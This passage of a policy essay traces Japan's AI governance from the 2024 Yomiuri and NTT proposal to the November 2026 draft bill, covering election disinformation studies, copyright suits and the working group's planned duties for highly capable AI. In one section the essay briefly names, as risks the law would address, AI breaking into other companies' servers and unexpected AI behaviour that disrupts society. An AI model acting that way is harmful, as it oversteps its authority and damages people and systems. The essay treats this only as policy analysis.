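Jiji does not say that AI produced any of the five claims, and someone could easily make a false claim about flat prices without it. When Ogasawara asked where people had encountered the falsehoods, 32.7% named television, 22.7% news sites and apps, and only 20.0% social media. Belief was highest among those who named television, at 84.9%. People may misremember where they heard something, and a broadcaster may have been quoting a politician or correcting the claim. Still, the survey supports the companies' fear that falsehood outpaces journalism, but gives them less reason to treat journalism as the cure.

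The proposal's warning about the attention economy has stronger evidence behind it. In the 2026 race for governor of Okinawa, six regional newspapers and Yuya Shibuya, a University of Tokyo researcher, examined YouTube videos about the election. Furuta (2026) reports in *SNS規制は効くのか。誰が確かめるのか* that there were 7,819 videos with about 183 million views, and that the two main candidates' official accounts drew only about 1.5% of those views. Reporters watched the 100 most popular videos and found that 60 were negative about one candidate, Denny Tamaki, and none was positive about him. None was negative about his rival, Genta Koja. The study shows how small a part candidates can play in what voters watch, but a negative video can be accurate, and the count did not separate AI content from the rest.

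Elsewhere, researchers and journalists have found plenty of AI content but little sign that it decided elections. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) covers 187,778 posts. About 5.9% of the election images in them were deepfakes, but harmful deepfakes drew only about 0.1% of views on X. For the American midterms of November 2026, Furuta cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. It counted 289 advertisements made or altered with AI, costing more than $187 million, compared with less than $50,000 spent on such advertisements in the whole 2024 election cycle.

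More than 90% of the 2026 money came from the Republican side, which lost both houses of Congress. Furuta also describes a fake video, released a week before the vote, in which a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine seemed to threaten campaign staff. The candidate won by more than seven points. In Wisconsin, a Republican House candidate posted several fake videos of an opponent and lost. Furuta concludes that there is so far no evidence that AI content decided the results.

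That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the fakes had no effect. The Republicans might have lost by more without their AI advertisements, and the candidate in Maine might have won by nine points. To measure an effect on votes, researchers would have to compare how similar voters voted after seeing or not seeing a fake, which none of these studies did. It is also getting harder for outsiders to study the platforms. Furuta notes that Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts, in August 2024, that X now charges heavily for data, and that Japan has no counterpart to the EU's rules on researchers' access.

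### The harder question of trust

In the joint proposal, Yomiuri and NTT were at least as concerned with trust as with votes. The evidence on trust is thinner, but it tends to support their warnings. The University of Tokyo researchers also collected 3.36 million posts on X from October and November 2025, using keywords related to false information. Criticism of politicians, parties and the media was the most common subject. The most common technique was discrediting, or attacking the source of a statement. The researchers worry that this leaves people unwilling to accept even correct information.

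The sample came from searches for talk about falsehood, so it would contain many accusations, and it can't show whether trust fell. It does show that much of the problem doesn't involve fake images, because a person can undermine confidence in a newspaper just by calling it a liar.

Generative AI makes that accusation easier. Furuta describes the "liar's dividend", in which someone caught on a genuine recording can say it is fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. He accepts that the damage to trust is difficult to measure. The best evidence would be a survey that followed the same people for several years and recorded what they saw and whom they trusted. Until someone does that, the companies' prediction about trust remains plausible but unproven. Their prediction of social collapse has had much less support, even in elections with very large amounts of AI content.

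### What the signatories and publishers did next

The newspapers' position on copyright hardened. In December 2024, eight months after the joint proposal's mild request, the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association submitted an opinion on the government's 2025 intellectual property plan that asked for new laws. In slides for a government panel in April 2026, the association listed this opinion among statements going back to May 2023 and said it had repeatedly called for news content to be protected.

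In August 2025 the Yomiuri sued Perplexity, an American company whose AI search engine writes answers from web pages. The Asahi and the business newspaper Nikkei brought their own case later that month. The joint proposal had warned in general terms about lost rewards, and these suits provided a specific example. Readers who get a newspaper's reporting from a search engine have less reason to visit the newspaper's website, so the newspaper loses advertising income or the chance to sell a subscription. The association issued a separate statement on AI search in April 2026.

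On AI in general, the Yomiuri's emphasis moved towards promotion. In December 2025 it published a new set of proposals, without NTT. The Japan News' *Generative AI Proposals* (2025), the paper's editorial on them in its English edition, still warns of fraud and fake information, but concludes that Japan must take the lead in developing AI and spreading its use, with high ethical standards. In 2024 the two companies had mainly asked how to restrain a technology that came largely from abroad. These aims are compatible, and the 2024 proposal had also called AI indispensable, but a government that wanted to support Japanese AI companies could use the 2025 editorial more easily.

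X Dignity Center's January 2026 proposal, which came from a panel that included Yamamoto, Toriumi and Shibuya, dealt with the conduct of the press. Neither Yomiuri nor NTT signed it, and it does not call for an AI statute. The panel wanted news organisations to publish rules for their own use of AI, have people check the results, and set up outside bodies to make their ethical standards effective. It also wanted them to check influential claims that look doubtful during elections and correct any that are false.

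The panel was also more candid about the press than the Yomiuri and NTT had been. In 2024 the companies presented journalism as a source of reliable information that AI might ruin. The panel warned that news organisations may put view counts and short-term advertising revenue first, and asked them to monitor one another for this. It wanted reporters to investigate how the large platforms design their AI, and to treat some of them as "new powers" that need the same scrutiny as the state.

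## Guidelines or binding law: Japan's choices from 2024 to 2026

On 11 April 2024, three days after the joint proposal, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published a white paper aimed at making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. The party was concerned that Japan would fall behind, whereas the Yomiuri and NTT had worried about what generative AI might destroy. For the next two years the government mostly shared the party's priority, though it did not rule out legislation. In May 2024 its AI strategy team wrote *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a discussion paper on the uses of soft law and the cases for hard law, with separate sections on disinformation and intellectual property.

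### The case for guidelines

Both sides set out their arguments in a public consultation, held from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, on a draft report about AI law. The government received 4,557 comments, 4,217 from individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, according to the AI Strategy Council secretariat's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025).

Many businesses preferred soft law because AI changes quickly. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, wanted rules based on soft law, with only the minimum necessary hard law, so that policy could keep up. Microsoft praised the voluntary guidelines of April 2024.

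Businesses also argued that Japan already had plenty of relevant law. The EU's AI Act treats software that assesses a borrower's creditworthiness as high-risk. The association pointed out that Japan's Instalment Sales Act and Money Lending Business Act already regulate this field, and argued that a new AI law should leave it alone. That argument is good for lending but weaker for a general chatbot, which belongs to no particular industry.

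The association also feared that penalties would discourage research and innovation. JEITA, the electronics industry's association, warned that rules only large companies could afford to follow would keep start-ups out of the market. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, said a broad ban on harmful AI could stop safety research, because researchers have to attack existing systems and build ones that behave badly.

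### The case for a statute

The draft report assumed that Japanese companies take compliance seriously, as Yoshinaga had argued. JEITA replied that this assumption was not a sound starting point because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. It added that many foreign firms have higher ethical standards than Japanese ones.

SoftBank, a telecommunications rival of NTT, expected some foreign firms to weigh the risk of penalties against the profits and move into grey areas. It thought they could drive domestic AI companies out of business if Japan let them, so it wanted the same rules for everyone. SoftBank had a commercial interest in this position because its subsidiary SB Intuitions develops Japanese AI models. But a guideline that only conscientious firms follow does put those firms at a disadvantage.

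Many individuals wanted penalties. They wrote about deepfake pornography, threats against artists by users of generative AI, and bots that disrupt websites while collecting data. One wanted a legal duty to label anything made even partly with AI. Organisations more often asked the government to keep investigations and certification light. People who answer a consultation aren't a representative sample, so the numbers are weak evidence of public opinion as a whole, but the responses show that the government knew of the demand for penalties before it wrote the bill. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association and NTT Data, an NTT subsidiary, were among the organisations that commented.

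In response, the secretariat added a plan for guidelines on reducing inappropriate output and disclosing information about AI systems. It also added examples of misuse that criminal law already covered. It did not propose penalties.

### What the AI Promotion Act does

The report came from the AI Strategy Council and a study group under it. According to the two bodies' own summary, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, the study group had met seven times since July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, businesses and others. Its member list includes Mihoko Matsubara, NTT's chief cybersecurity strategist. Her seat allowed NTT to take part in the discussion, but it doesn't show that the joint proposal influenced the law.

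The group wanted to regulate only where companies were unlikely to act voluntarily. According to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024), it wanted legislation on one point, to let the government ask domestic and foreign companies for information when a serious problem occurred. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba called for an early bill.

Parliament enacted the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Much of the act concerns promoting AI. It created a headquarters of the prime minister and all other ministers, and requires a national AI plan. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives the goal as making Japan the easiest country to develop and use AI in, which is very close to the LDP's aim of the previous year.

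日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, sets out the provisions that matter most here:

- **Article 7** requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local government measures.
- **Article 16** tells the state to gather information on AI and analyse cases in which someone's improper use or development of it has violated people's rights or interests. The state can then give businesses guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures".
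- **Article 2 of the supplementary provisions** tells the government to review how the act is working and to change it if necessary.

Neither Article 7 nor Article 16 carries a penalty. If a chatbot wrote a false report that a candidate took bribes, the government could investigate the case, question the chatbot's developer and advise it to change the system. The developer would have a legal duty to cooperate but would face no fine if it refused.

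The act is therefore a statute, but it works much like soft law. Still, a company would find it harder to justify ignoring a request based on an act of parliament than ignoring the guidelines. The act also gave the government a way to find out whether companies would cooperate.

### Comply or explain on copyright

The government also chose soft law for copyright, with a comply-or-explain code on generative AI and intellectual property. A company either follows each principle or explains publicly why it does not. If a principle called for a description of training data, for example, a developer could publish one or explain why it was keeping the data secret.

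Japan already used "comply or explain" for the governance of listed companies. It works reasonably well there because investors can sell their shares if they dislike a company's explanation. A newspaper has much less power over an AI developer. The developer may simply explain that it will not discuss its training data, and the newspaper would still need a contract or a lawsuit to get paid. The code could make AI development more transparent, but it falls well short of the enforceable protection that the Yomiuri and NTT requested.

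### Why the government changed course in 2026

The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and was revising it six months later. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* attributes the revision to rapid advances in AI. The draft revision highlighted the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. It also included support for technology that detects AI-generated content.

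Opinion among the government's advisers and in the LDP was shifting too. The party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published in May, has a section on moving from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust". In June, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council, whose usual job is to remove rules, argued in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (2026) that modernising the rules could mean adding or strengthening them where the risk justified it. The government was still promoting AI, however. In July, parliament eased limits on the use of personal data for AI development while strengthening safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

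In October 2026 the Cabinet Office set up a seven-member working group to review the law, chaired by University of Tokyo professor George Shishido. Three of the seven had sat on the study group behind the 2025 act. At the first meeting, on 28 October, members said Article 16 worked in some respects but not in others. One problem was that it was written for cases where a violation had already happened, so it was unclear whether the government could demand a report when there was only a risk of a violation. Another was that industry laws mostly regulate the use of AI, which left the development and testing of models without rules.

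Members also warned against treating every problem as a matter for AI law. Companies that could not tell whether a rule applied to them might hold back, and rules that Japan could not enforce abroad would burden mainly Japanese firms. Some raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where people's safety was at risk.

The group's outline of 18 November gave a more concrete reason for change. Some businesses had not cooperated with the state's inquiries under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The group did not name the businesses or the inquiries, so readers cannot judge how serious the refusals were. The refusals weaken the case for voluntary cooperation, but they weaken Yoshinaga's argument less, because it was about Japanese companies and the businesses that refused may have been foreign.

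### Duties for the most capable AI

The working group kept the policy of promoting AI and left most risks to existing laws and guidelines, rather than regulating AI in general. New duties would apply only to providers of highly capable AI, and only for three dangers: cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons, and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself that could seriously disrupt society. The group also considered exempting specialised services that pose little risk.

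IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo news agency report, gives examples of the safety measures. Providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers.

If a provider's safeguards were too weak, the government would first recommend improvements. If the provider ignored the recommendation, the government could order it to act, and the provider would face punishment only if it disobeyed the order. A provider could also face a penalty for failing to report a serious incident or to supply information that the government demanded. The working group called these penalties "indirect" because weak safeguards would not themselves be an offence.

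This design addresses much of the worry about innovation, since a company would get a warning and a chance to correct its mistakes. It is less suited to emergencies, because a recommendation followed by an order may take too long if, for example, an AI is already attacking a hospital's computers. This is presumably why some members had raised the idea of emergency orders.

The group left open how capable an AI must be to fall under the rules. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the threshold in California's law is 10<sup>26</sup>. One objection at the October meeting was that developers will need less and less computing power, so the government should also test what a model can do. The outline would expand the role of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which already evaluates models.

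### What the companies wanted

On 11 November the working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three foreign ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). The Cabinet Office withheld the slides of Sakana AI and OpenAI. 日本時事新聞 describes the positions of three of the other four companies.

Anthropic favoured binding law the most. It considered voluntary efforts by AI companies "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. Binding duties could include reporting serious incidents and publishing a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to recognise one another's model evaluations and reports, so that developers would need only one of each.

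Google warned against a "rigid approach" and opposed duties that apply before a company releases an AI. It wanted companies to report only incidents such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. But it wanted safety standards to cover every provider, regardless of its size, its country or whether it published its model's weights (the numbers others need to run the model themselves). SB Intuitions asked for protection of trade secrets. Like its parent company two years earlier, it also asked for rules that applied equally to foreign services.

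Each position suited the company that took it. Anthropic sells in many countries, so shared evaluations would save it money, while standards for everyone would also bind Google's smaller rivals. Still, a leading developer's request for binding rules on its own products matters, because the strongest argument for soft law had been that hard law would drive such companies away.

The outline of 18 November reflected several of these requests. The group wanted Japanese rules to fit with those abroad, protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate reports. It also wanted to cover foreign services that have a certain level of use in Japan.

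### The bill and the reported penalties

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. According to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, the bill would require advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and would let the government punish those that disobeyed its orders. Jiji wrote that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wanted to finalise the bill soon and submit it to parliament. The AI Promotion Act therefore still had no penalties in early December 2026.

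Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and up to a year in prison for individuals. He expected the government to submit the bill in the 2027 ordinary session. He gave no source for the penalties, and neither the Jiji report nor the summary of Kyodo's report mentions an amount, so the figures remain unconfirmed.

If they are right, the fine would be small for a leading AI company. California's maximum fine is $1 million, and the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million. Executives might worry more about prison, or about the government publicly naming a company that disobeyed. Enforcement would also depend on whether Japan could reach the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have Japanese units, but an order is useless against an open-weight model if nobody can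 identify its developer.

### How the law compares with the joint proposal

| Issue | Joint proposal, April 2024 | Enacted law and codes | Planned amendment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Strong, enforceable limits on generative AI | Duty to label AI-made images and videos online | Outside its scope |
| National security | Strong, enforceable limits on generative AI | Duty to cooperate with the state, without penalties | Safety duties on cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism |
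| Copyright | Updated law with enforceable protection | Voluntary comply-or-explain code | Outside its scope |
| Foreign firms | Open question of how far Japanese rules should reach | Requests for cooperation, without penalties | Same duties if the service has enough use in Japan |
| Who carries the duty | The "middle B" between AI supplier and customer | Businesses that use AI | The upstream provider |

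On elections, Japan now has a statute, but it is much milder than the Yomiuri and NTT seem to have wanted. The labelling rule of July 2026 covers only images and videos, so a false news report in plain text would need no label. The planned amendment to the AI Promotion Act would not fill this gap, because it would punish only providers and does not cover disinformation.

The joint proposal and the working group come closest on national security, but the two companies started from lost trust, while the working group started from hacking, weapons and AI that acts on its own. The group cited the growing danger since the start of 2026, the laws in California and the EU, and the businesses that had refused to cooperate as its reasons for legislating. These reasons are enough to explain the change of course without any influence from the joint proposal.

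The clearest disagreement is over who should carry the duty. The Yomiuri and NTT favoured the "middle B", while the working group thought it more reasonable for the upstream provider to make the AI safe and was wary of placing the same duties on a company that merely builds that AI into its own product.

Both approaches make sense for the risks they address. A travel agency is best placed to correct its own booking assistant's mistakes about refunds. But if the underlying model can explain how to make a biological weapon, the developer is much better placed to fix it, and that fix protects the customers of every business that uses the model.
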